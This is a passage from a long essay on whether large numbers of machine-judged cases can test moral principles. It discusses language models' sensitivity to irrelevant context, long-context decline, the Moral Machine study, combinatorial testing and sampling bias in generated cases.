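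Lazar says that moral sensitivity in written cases "basically seems solved", unless the test is too easy. It may be, since the researchers favoured cases with clear moral vocabulary, the kind of clue they had removed in 2025. An average can also hide a single serious omission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lists ten features of the mugging. In the cluttered version, nine of them reappear with a similarity of 0.88, but the threat is missing and its closest match scores 0.60. The average is still 0.85. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes, and that a model giving the same generic answer to everything would seem perfectly stable. A model that overlooked the threat in both versions would also seem stable.

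The test is good evidence that current models aren't easily distracted, but much weaker evidence that they notice everything that matters. Some of the improvement since 2025 is probably real, because the models are newer and wrote out their reasoning. Repeating the 2025 comparison with the newer models and with people would show how much of the improvement is real.

### The same reasons and a different verdict

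The short stories come from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether they change models' verdicts. In an unpleasant story, a drunk man at a railway station grabs your sleeve. In a pleasant one, you have a picnic under a linden tree. The researchers put a story before each case and asked four models what they would do. The table shows the probability that a model chose the option that follows a common moral rule. It covers cases where one option is clearly better, such as a choice between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring them.

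| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama lost nearly 30 points after unpleasant stories and about 20 after a neutral one, so most of its drop came from having any extra text. Qwen lost 12 points, and only after unpleasant stories. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, lost one point. Even a one-point drop would mean about 1,000 more rule-breaking choices in 100,000 easy cases if something equally unpleasant came before each one.

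Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context reduced Qwen's loss to about 2 points but slightly increased Gemma's and Llama's. Written reasoning helped Qwen more reliably. On a smaller set of 50 cases, unpleasant stories lowered its score from 95.5% to 88.0% without reasoning and from 99.4% to 98.2% with it. In some of that reasoning, Qwen seems to have misunderstood the question, because it predicted what a person in a bad mood would probably do instead of making a moral judgment.

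The researchers also used 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Qwen blamed the writer alone 49% of the time with no story, 22% after a neutral story and 12% after an unpleasant one. A classifier found hardly any change in which of the five moral foundations the models' explanations mentioned, even though their verdicts changed.

This is possible because a judge has to weigh the relevant features after identifying them. A model could list family duty, the relatives' need for care and the women's unpaid work in every version of the Patel case, yet side with Anika in one version and her father in another. If the considerations are nearly balanced, a small change in their weights is enough to reverse the verdict. The format of the Reddit test also made a mismatch more likely. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation,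 so the explanation could not have guided it. (The classifier's five categories are broad too, so it may have missed smaller changes in the reasons.)

Testing a principle requires verdicts, but the models weren't asked for any in the 1,000-case test, so it can't show whether they would have kept them. GPT-4.1's results suggest that larger models are hard to sway on easy cases. Reasoning probably makes the 2026 models even harder to sway, but Shaw and colleagues didn't test any of those models.

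### What happens as the context fills up

If a model judges each case in a separate stateless call, judging more cases doesn't make it less accurate. But when someone puts many cases into one prompt to compare them, accuracy tends to fall as the context window fills. This effect, which researchers call context rot, resembles fatigue.

*Oolong* (2025) describes a test similar to judging many cases at once. In its synthetic version, the model reads a long document made up of many small classification tasks and answers questions about the totals, so it has to classify the items and then combine the results. As the document grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), GPT-5's score fell from 85.6 to 46.4 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 90.9 to 62.4. A 100-word case is roughly 140 tokens, so 128,000 tokens is about 900 cases.

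Newer models are much better at finding things in long texts. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model must find a particular one of eight similar items in a long conversation. At lengths between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by the website CodingFleet. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%.

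But finding one case is easier than comparing hundreds. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes that the best models have largely mastered RULER, the standard long-context test, but GPT-5.4 began to do worse on the *Oolong* tasks at around 40,000 tokens, or about 300 cases. So Astra's score for finding items doesn't show how well it would compare them.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse on longer inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the decline to length itself. Across five models, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes it mainly to competing information. In five small open models, adding a single statement that gave a rival answer to the question made the loss of accuracy 9 to 110 times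 as large, while length explained little. If competition is also the main problem for large models, they may struggle to compare moral cases, because a thorough test of one principle includes many that are nearly identical. A model comparing 300 broken promises could easily mistake one borrower's excuse for another's.

A language model could also invent a fact. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points in accuracy when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most also became more likely to make up answers about things the documents didn't contain.

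The obvious remedy is to divide the work. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a system in which several copies of a smaller model, each limited to 8,000 tokens, share a document. On documents longer than 40,000 tokens, the system matched GPT-5.4, which read the whole text in one call. For moral cases, a model could judge each one separately and then compare small groups. But somebody would have to choose the groups, and the model could miss a conflict between two cases in different groups.

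### Famous cases with one fact changed

Suppose someone rewrites Switch so that the five people on the main track are already dead. Diverting the wagon would now kill one person and save nobody. The rest of the wording is almost identical to a story that appears many times in models' training data, usually followed by a discussion of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Because a model produces likely continuations of a text, it may answer the new case as if it were the original.

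There is little evidence on whether models do this with moral dilemmas. Himmelreich had a related worry that merely naming the trolley problem "risks activating trained defaults", so he described it in one version of his prompt. But his description kept the usual facts, so it can't show whether a model would notice a changed one. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) used altered cases, with trolleys heading towards five lobsters, five sleeping people or nothing, but each case is only a sentence or two long, so the change is hard to miss.

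A better test would hide the change in familiar wording and include some changes that should reverse the verdict and some that should not. Tests with distractors reward a model for ignoring what is new, so a model that answered every trolley case as if it were Switch would get a perfect score on them but fail whenever the new fact mattered. Without results from the better test, we can't say whether the newest models still make this mistake or whether written reasoning prevents it.

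Philosophers often construct counterexamples by changing one fact in a well-known case. Thomson's Loop differs from Switch only in that the side track curves back to the main track. A model that missed this difference would in effect be judging Switch again, so its verdict would be no evidence about Loop. It would call diverting the trolley permissible, and researchers would record that answer as a counterexample to double effect. They would have no reason to check it, because many philosophers give the same verdict on Loop.

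## What a large number of cases can show about a principle

Suppose a model has none of these faults. It detects the curve in Thomson's side track, weighs every fact properly, and reaches only verdicts that Ines would accept after thinking them over. It still isn't clear what she would gain if it judged a million cases instead of 300.

Premise 3 is that a principle gains support from each case it passes. But a single failure can refute a principle, as the mugger's case refutes Ines's, which excuses breaking a promise only to prevent a far worse harm. Ten million earlier successes could not have proved her principle, because the next case could still have been a counterexample.

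This applies only to principles that allow no exceptions. The mugger case doesn't refute "Other things being equal, keep your promises", because a threat makes other things unequal.

How much an exception matters also depends on what the principle is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. For an investor, "buy low and sell high" is the standard of success but a hopeless guide, and "have a diversified portfolio" is a much more useful one. A moral guide that fails once in 100,000 decisions is excellent, but a standard that fails once is a wrong explanation, or at best an incomplete one.

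### The rule of three

Surviving many cases can't show that a principle has no counterexamples, but it can show that they are rare. Suppose counterexamples make up a proportion *p* of some population of cases, and the model draws *n* cases from it at random. The chance that it meets no counterexample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run, we set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

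$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If *n* independently drawn cases produce no counterexample to a principle, the 95% upper bound on the rate of counterexamples is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a principle about promises, testing 300 promises without finding a counterexample gives a bound of about 1%, and testing 1,000,000 gives about 0.0003%.

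Passing a large number of cases supports a principle because a larger sample is more likely to include rare counterexamples. Suppose, for illustration, that people make one promise in 10,000 under threat. A sample of 300 promises would have about a 3% chance of including one, whereas a sample of a million would include about 100. Ines could have found the flaw in her principle by having the model sample enough promises, without needing Priya to imagine the case.

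But the bound holds only for the population from which the model drew its cases. A million loans like Tomas's would give Ines a bound for loans but not for promises to muggers. The draws also have to be independent. If a language model writes a million cases by changing the names and sums in 500 plots, it has made closer to 500 independent draws, for which the bound is 0.6%.

Standards raise a harder problem because they are supposed to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones, though philosophers disagree about how far-fetched a case can be and still count. We could estimate what proportion of last year's promises people made under threat, but there is no such proportion for all possible promises. Whoever writes the cases decides how often threats occur in them, so a bound of three in a million depends on that person's choices as well as on the principle.

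Random sampling is also a slow way to choose between rival principles. If two principles disagree on one case in 100,000, a million random cases will include only about ten on which they disagree. A program can often find those ten by working out what each principle implies, before anyone judges them. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they used disagreement between models to decide which requests to examine. A machine may therefore help more by sorting huge numbers of cases than by judging them.

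### Features that change one another's weight

A tester can change one feature of a case and keep the rest fixed, instead of drawing cases at random. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes this as a standard method in moral philosophy, by which we conclude that a factor matters if two cases differ only in that factor and also differ morally. Push and Drop are nearly such a pair, because the main difference between them is physical contact.

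A factor need not make the same difference in every case. In *The additive fallacy*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (1988) named the mistake of assuming that it does, as if each feature had a fixed weight and the verdict depended on the total. G. E. Moore had warned in 1903 that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who work well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

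Promises made under threat show how adding up moral reasons can go wrong. The numbers in this table are invented and represent the strength of someone's moral reason to hand over £50.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---:|---:|
| **No promise** | 0 | 0 |
| **Promise** | 5 | 0 |

A tester who starts with a case that has neither a promise nor a threat, and changes one feature at a time, will find that a promise adds 5 and a threat adds nothing. Adding these effects gives 5 for a promise made under threat, but the right answer is 0, because the threat stops the promise from counting at all, rather than outweighing it as a sick child might outweigh a lunch appointment. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other.

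According to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons, any feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against the act, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. Being funny is normally a reason to make a remark, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and a stronger reason than usual if the mood is unduly sombre. Holism implies only that every feature could change its role, not that every feature does. But if many do, a principle can pass a test of each feature separately and still fail when two of them occur together.

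### Judging every combination

Judging every combination of features becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which a machine judging 1,000 cases a second would finish in under 18 minutes. Forty features have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take the same machine about 35 years.

Even then, the test would be exhaustive only for the features on the list. If Ines draws up her list while thinking about loans, she may include the size of the debt and the wealth of the lender but not whether anyone made a threat. Her principle could then survive all 1,048,576 cases the list can generate without being tested on one that involves a threat.

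One way to get a better list is to start from things that have happened to people. To study whether models help users get around unjust or absurd rules, Lazar and his collaborators searched online forums for people who wanted that kind of help. They then classified the reasons a rule might not deserve obedience, the reasons for making an exception, and the institutions involved, and generated cases to fill the resulting grid. The list still depends on what they found and how they sorted it, but they didn't have to imagine every kind of bad rule themselves.

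### Covering every pair

Software testers have the same problem, because a program with 40 on-or-off settings has 1.1 trillion configurations. They often use a covering array, a much smaller set of tests that includes every combination of any two settings, or of any three or more if they want a stricter test. For three features of a promise, four cases cover every pair:

| Promise | Made under threat | Breach would stay secret | About money |
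|---|---|---|---|
| To help a sister move house | No | No | No |
| To repay a loan the lender has forgotten | No | Yes | Yes |
| To pay the mugger £50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| To pray every night for a kidnapper | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. The saving grows quickly as the list gets longer. Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, programmed a construction for the mathematics software SageMath. It covers every pair among 20 features with eight cases, and every pair among 40 with nine.

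A set of cases that covers every pair of features can miss a counterexample that requires three at once. The table, for example, contains no promise about money, made under threat, whose breach would stay secret. With eight cases and 20 features, each pair also appears alongside 18 other features that may hide its effect. If the only promise that is both about money and made under threat is also one whose breach would save a life, Ines's principle will give the right verdict for the wrong reason.

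According to *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019), if no failure depends on more than, say, four features, testing every combination of four is as good as testing everything. For software, a limit of six often seems to be enough. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the American standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most failures and that nearly all involve at most six. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) reports that testing pairs detects about half of software faults and testing combinations of six detects over 99%.

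The results vary between programs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe a study of spacecraft planning software in which testing pairs found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) examines control software for trains and suggests that even testing every combination of four may not give reasonable assurance. There seems to be no comparable count for moral principles, so nobody knows whether testing pairs, or combinations of six, would be enough.

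A failed test also doesn't show which combination of features caused the failure. Ines doesn't need to know this to refute her principle, but to revise it she has to compare further cases and find out whether the threat or the money mattered.

### What 15 million decisions revealed

The best evidence that a large number of cases can uncover interactions comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors how a driverless car should act when it cannot avoid killing someone. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. The dilemmas combined 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor, a criminal and a dog, and varied whether they were crossing legally. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

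They began with a model that a person can read and understand. It gives each kind of character a weight and adds up the weights on each side of the road. It then adjusts the totals if saving a side requires the car to swerve, or if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. If the totals are *v*_L for the left and *v*_R for the right, the probability that someone saves the left side is

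$$P(\text{save left}) = \frac{e^{v_L}}{e^{v_L}+e^{v_R}}$$

Each weight is the same in every dilemma, so this model makes the additive assumption that Kagan criticised.

Agrawal and colleagues then trained a neural network, a program that can learn very complicated patterns, to predict the same decisions. It did worse than the simple model when trained on few decisions but better when trained on many, which meant that people's decisions contained regularities the simple model had missed.

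To find these regularities, they looked for dilemmas on which the two models disagreed most. Comparing the simple model directly with people's answers may seem more natural, but the biggest differences are then often flukes. Suppose the answers *y* equal the true pattern *f*(*x*) plus random noise with variance σ². The average squared error of the simple model *g*(*x*) is then

$$E[(y-g(x))^2] = E[(f(x)-g(x))^2] + \sigma^2$$

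Only the first term on the right measures what the model has missed. The noise averages σ², but it is much larger in some dilemmas than in others, and the more dilemmas there are, the more extreme the worst flukes become. In the largest mismatch, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did, and the network predicted 17% for the odd one. (A result that lopsided from 649 people looks more like a fault in the data than ordinary chance.)

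The researchers then read through the dilemmas on which the models' predictions differed and looked for what they had in common. In many of them, a person crossing illegally was in the car's path and an animal crossing legally was in the other lane. The simple model combined the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and often predicted that people would sacrifice the person, but most people saved the person. The researchers added a rule that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals, along with similar rules for age and other contrasts, then fitted the model again and repeated the search.

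After four rounds, the readable model predicted 76.8% of decisions correctly, up from 75.6%, and matched the network. The improvement is small, but even always giving the majority's answer to each dilemma would score only 80.4%. Agrawal and colleagues also gave a second version of the model every interaction between two or three features and discarded the ones that didn't help. It did worse than the first version had after one round.

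The brute-force version probably failed because of its list of features. Described in terms of the original characters, "humans against animals" is at least as complex as an interaction between 20 features, while software testers worry about interactions between at most six. Once someone names it, it is a single yes-or-no feature. The number of interacting features depends on how we describe the cases, so a better description can help more than millions of extra verdicts, although Agrawal and colleagues needed millions of verdicts to see which description was missing.

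### Three interactions and their limits

The later rounds revealed subtler patterns, and the researchers recruited 2,086 people to test three of them in preregistered experiments. In one pattern, criminals seemed to lose the protection that other humans got when the alternative was an animal. In the new experiment, people chose to save a criminal over a dog 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the circumstances, compared with 79% to 91% for other people.

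When the car was heading for a girl who was crossing illegally, and the alternative was to hit an old woman, 66% of Moral Machine visitors saved the girl. Only 53% saved the girl's side when another woman was added to each side, a change that would make no difference in an additive model. When the girl was crossing legally, the extra women made hardly any difference. People seem to excuse a child for crossing illegally but not an adult who is with her. The follow-up gives this finding less support, because three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant but run in the opposite direction from the original ones in the supplementary table. Either two column headings were swapped or the effect reversed.

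The last pattern concerned roads with no crossing signal. When the car was heading for the person people valued less, such as a man rather than a woman, they treated him almost as if he were crossing illegally, but they gave the more valued person the benefit of the doubt. The same pattern appeared in the new experiment.

Researchers have since automated parts of the method. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports using it with Centaur, an AI model of human behaviour, to build a readable model that predicted people's choices as well as Centaur. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) aims to automate core parts of the method, using a language model to help with work that Agrawal and colleagues did by hand. If such systems can reliably name the missing features, a machine could help Ines improve her list as well as work through it.

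Agrawal and colleagues' final model predicts people's verdicts but doesn't justify them. In the model, a criminal's basic weight is −0.09 and a dog's is 0.33, and another term counts against large people when the alternative is to kill athletes. The researchers set out to describe moral psychology, so they always changed the model to fit the verdicts. Someone using reflective equilibrium could instead discard the verdicts about large people as prejudiced, and no number of similar verdicts would oblige her to accept them.

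Treating flukes as they did would also be risky in moral philosophy. They dismissed the answers of the 649 people because similar dilemmas had gone the other way, and they were very probably right. But a good counterexample often differs from similar cases in one fact that changes the verdict. Anyone who automatically distrusted verdicts that went against those in similar cases would have distrusted Priya's verdict about the mugger, since most promises to pay £50 are binding.

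### Whether the exceptions run out

Dancy would doubt that finding more interactions brings anyone closer to a correct set of principles. As the leading particularist, he denies that moral thought depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles, on this view, as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

Suppose Ines adds an exception for promises made under threat. That exception would release a teenager who promised to be home by midnight because her mother would otherwise have kept the car keys. The mother was entitled to make that threat, so Ines needs an exception to her exception, and she may need more after that. If any feature of a case can matter differently in a new setting, a million successes show only that the principle held in those million cases.

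Generalists, who think morality is best understood through principles, reply that a principle can allow for such changes. For example, the principle "A promise binds unless someone obtained it by a threat they had no right to make" lets a promise count in one case and not in another. Kant arguably held a principle of this form, that happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Other generalists make the condition part of the reason. They say that the reason to pay was always a freely made promise, and that this reason doesn't change. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that some reasons seem never to change, such as the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, which always counts against it.

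Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit every case would be "cosmic accidents". This would matter less for a guide, which only has to give the right answers, than for a standard, which has to explain them. Generalists respond that whether a principle is an accident depends on what goodness and rightness are, which holism doesn't settle. Selim Berker raises a different objection to particularism. Particularists say that a reason counts in favour of an act but deny that any finite rule describes how reasons combine to produce a verdict, and he thinks this leaves "counting in favour" without a clear meaning.

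Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give the generalist argument most relevant to exhaustive case-testing. They argue that some people reliably judge new kinds of case, and that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations affect one another in regular ways. If they are right, a long enough search could in principle find all of these considerations. Mark Schroeder objects that we often gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles, and that McKeever and Ridge overestimate how reliably people judge new cases. Richard Holton takes an intermediate position, on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it but no finite set of principles explains them all. On his view, a machine could keep discovering correct principles forever.

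Large-scale testing could give some evidence about who is right. If the number of exceptions is finite, new ones should become rarer as cases accumulate, provided the cases keep introducing new features. The Moral Machine can't supply this evidence, even though the simple model caught up with the network after four rounds of revision. The website made every dilemma from the same 20 characters, two lanes and a crossing signal, so the exceptions were bound to run out.

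## Why a skewed set of cases is not cured by volume

The Moral Machine would not have tested any new kind of exception if ten times as many people had visited it. Any set of cases that omits the ones that matter, or contains too few of them, has the same problem. Premise 4 of the argument assumes that this problem doesn't arise. But cases can matter for different reasons, so a set that is good for one purpose may be bad for another.

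### Three ways for a case to matter

A case can matter because it is common, because a wrong verdict would do great harm, or because rival principles imply different verdicts on it. Ines's two principles about promises, for example, conflict only when breaking a promise would leave nobody worse off.

| Promise | Common | High stakes | Separates the two principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| To meet a friend at six | Yes | No | No |
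| A drug company's promise to report dangerous side effects | No | Yes | No |
| To scatter a dead man's ashes at sea | No | No | Yes |

If Ines wants a guide for daily life, she should care about how often each kind of case comes up and how serious a mistake would be. But to find out which principle is correct, she needs cases like the ashes, however rare they are. So a claim that a principle "fits 97% of cases" means little until we know who chose the cases and why.

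### Sampling situations as well as people

In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik accused his colleagues of thinking carefully about which people to study but testing them in whatever situations were convenient, then drawing conclusions about situations in general. He proposed representative design, in which experimenters draw situations at random from the environment they want to learn about, or construct situations that preserve its features. In *Representative Design* (1998), his former student Kenneth Hammond stated the underlying rule that we may generalise only to circumstances we have sampled.

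*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how Brunswik did this in 1944. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her day and stopped her at random moments to ask the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 judgments about objects that no experimenter had picked.

The choice of test questions can create a finding. Psychologists used to ask people questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore had more inhabitants, and how sure they were. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 80% of the time. In 1991 Gigerenzer and colleagues suggested that researchers had chosen too many questions on which a sensible clue misleads. For example, Atlanta has one of the busiest airports in the United States, which usually goes with a large population, but Baltimore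 had more people. When the team drew pairs of German cities at random, people were right 71.7% of the time and their average confidence was 70.8%. On a selected set of questions, they were right 52.9% of the time and their average confidence was 66.7%. A later review of 130 sets of results found the same pattern. The choice of dilemmas could similarly make a principle look better or worse than it is.

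Representative sampling doesn't always change the result. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported a difference and three did not.

Brunswik also objected to grid designs, which use every combination of feature values equally often. In life, some features tend to occur together. Promises made under threat, for example, are probably about money more often than other promises are. A grid misrepresents how often features occur together and may include combinations that never occur. But Ines has to separate the threat from the money to find out which one matters. A set of cases that is right for estimating how well a principle works in daily life is therefore often wrong for finding out why it fails. Even among researchers who followed Brunswik, 33 of 42 studies with made-up cases used grids,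 and only three kept the natural combinations.

Björkman suggested in 1969 that samples should instead favour whatever is most important for coping with the real world. Such samples would include more high-stakes cases, but somebody would have to decide what is important.

### A precise wrong answer

Suppose a principle agrees with our considered judgments in 98% of sacrificial dilemmas and 70% of everyday cases. These figures are invented. A researcher tests it on a set in which 95% of the cases are dilemmas. The measured fit is

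$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 70\% = 96.6\%$$

In the life of someone for whom only 1% of moral decisions are sacrificial dilemmas, the fit is

$$0.01 \times 98\% + 0.99 \times 70\% = 70.3\%$$

The test is wrong by about 26 percentage points. To see what more cases would do, we need the standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent cases, it is

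$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Cases | Measured fit | Standard error | Fit in this life | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 96.6% | 0.57 points | 70.3% | 26.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 96.6% | 0.018 points | 70.3% | 26.3 points |

With 1,000 cases, the researcher would report a fit of 96.6%, give or take about 1.1 points. With a million, the margin would shrink to 0.04 points, which would make her much more confident in the same figure without making it more accurate.

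The larger test does contain evidence of the problem, since the principle fails about 15,000 of the 50,000 everyday cases. Someone looking for counterexamples would find plenty, and reporting everyday cases separately would reveal the 70% pass rate that the overall average hides.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for errors like this one. Take a population of *N* cases, of which a test includes *n*, so that it covers a share *f* = *n*/*N*. Let *G* be 1 for a case the principle fits and 0 for a case it doesn't. Let *R* be 1 for a case in the test and 0 for a case outside it. The error of the test's average is the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which here are √(*f*(1 − *f*)) for *R* and σ for *G*. So if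 *r* is the correlation,

$$\text{error} = \frac{r\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f} = r \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The correlation *r* is positive if the test is more likely to include cases that the principle fits. The middle term gets smaller as the test covers more of the population, and σ is larger when the fit varies more from case to case. The identity holds for any sampling method, provided the recorded verdicts are right.

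For the invented principle, suppose there are 100 million cases in the population and a million in the test. Then *f* is 0.01, the middle term is 9.95 and σ is 0.457. An error of 0.263 requires a correlation of only 0.058, which most researchers would call weak. A random sample of just three cases would typically miss the true fit by about the same amount, since 0.457/√3 is 0.264. The million skewed cases, like the thousand, therefore estimate the overall fit about as accurately as three random ones.

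Meng applies the identity to opinion polls before the 2016 American presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and telling pollsters so. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would give no better an estimate of his vote share than a random sample of about 400. Random sampling avoids this problem because it makes the correlation shrink as the population grows, but nothing makes it shrink when people select themselves or researchers select cases. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

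A test that covered every case would avoid this problem, because the error is zero when *f* is 1. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes the related point that a 99% sample would have almost no error even if it were somewhat biased, which isn't true of samples that are merely big. Lower coverage can also be useful. In one of Meng's comparisons, records covering 80% of a population are more accurate than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate, unless the records' correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. But nobody could collect 80% of the promises people made last year, and there is no complete list of possible promises.

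Researchers also can't calculate *r* from the test alone, since every case in the test has *R* = 1 and there are no cases with *R* = 0 to compare them with. Pollsters can calculate it once officials have counted the votes, but researchers have no equivalent count that shows a moral principle's true fit.

### A million cases from 50 templates

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. They needn't shift the measured fit, but they make it look more precise than it is. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this, because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. If *n* cases come in equal groups of *m*, their effective sample size is

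$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ measures how alike the results are within a group. If ρ is 0, the results for cases from one template are no more alike than any others. If ρ is 1, the principle passes or fails all the cases from a template together, so the effective sample size is the number of templates.

Suppose a model writes a million cases from 50 templates, with 20,000 from each, and ρ is 0.3. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/(1 + 19,999 × 0.3), or about 167. A thousand cases from the same templates would already be worth about 149, so the other 999,000 add the equivalent of 18. If the researcher instead wrote 500 templates and used each twice, her thousand cases would be worth about 769. New templates are much more valuable than new cases, just as Huang's 1.35 million calls could not add a dilemma to his set. (The formula assumes that someone chose the templates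 fairly. If all 50 are about trolleys, the 167 are too.)

### How alike machine-written texts are

Language models tend to repeat themselves when a request has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured the similarity between answers using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. In 79% of cases, the answers one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly produced variations on time as a river or time as a weaver.

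Answers to the same request should be somewhat alike, so the similarity of models' answers needs to be compared with that of people's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with people and found that the models' answers were more alike in all 13 languages tested. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so asking a second model adds more variety than asking the first one again.

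Embeddings can exaggerate the problem, though. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and at 0.61 with a method that matches answers sentence by sentence. The researchers then scored 18 models on a scale where 1 means that switching models adds no more variety than asking the same model again, and 0 means it adds as much as picking answers at random from all the requests. Embeddings gave 0.905 and sentence matching gave 0.805. The models differed most in features such as headings and opening phrases. These differences don't help to test a principle, because the mugger case is the same with or without a heading.

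Qiu and colleagues also compared models released from 2024 to 2026. On most of the measures that changed, answers from the same model became more similar over that period, and answers from different models became less similar. This is another reason to use several models to write cases.

Even a model that repeats itself sometimes produces something unusual. The 1.1 million poems in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), written by 16 models, relied heavily on a few stock words, openings and rhymes, but every model also had a "long tail" of less common material. A very large set of machine-written cases might therefore contain some surprising ones, but a researcher would have to search for them. Changing the models has so far reduced repetition only a little. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), two methods of doing this reduced the sameness of answers on two creative tasks by 2.4% to 6.6%.

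These studies looked at open-ended writing in general, so they don't measure ρ for moral cases, but moral cases show signs of the same tendency. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) used GPT-4o to write scenarios about different kinds of moral concern. Care and fairness tended to be better represented than sanctity, so the researchers selected scenarios to even out the numbers and ended with 1,068 for care and 803 for sanctity.

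Asking for each kind of case separately helps, but the cases still come in groups. Yuan and colleagues had two models each write ten dilemmas for every combination of a subject area and a pair of values, such as truth and loyalty. Their totals imply 92 combinations, with about 19 usable dilemmas in each. If the correlation ρ within each combination were 0.3, the 1,730 dilemmas would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones.

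### Fifty thousand unbalanced dilemmas

A generated set can also be skewed in how it arranges the features of its cases. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports this skew in a study by Takemoto, who automatically generated 50,000 driving dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. Each offered a choice between "Case 1" and "Case 2". In the dilemmas about numbers, the larger group was paired 6,256 times with Case 1 and only 2,086 times with Case 2. The dilemmas about age, sex, fitness, social status and species were each also split about three to one. In all 24,831 dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, each group was paired with the same label.

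A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to have views about numbers, age and sex. Oh and Demberg became suspicious when they relabelled the options as (A) and (B) for a small Llama model. The model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, yet the analysis still found strong moral preferences. With 50,000 cases, these false preferences were highly statistically significant.

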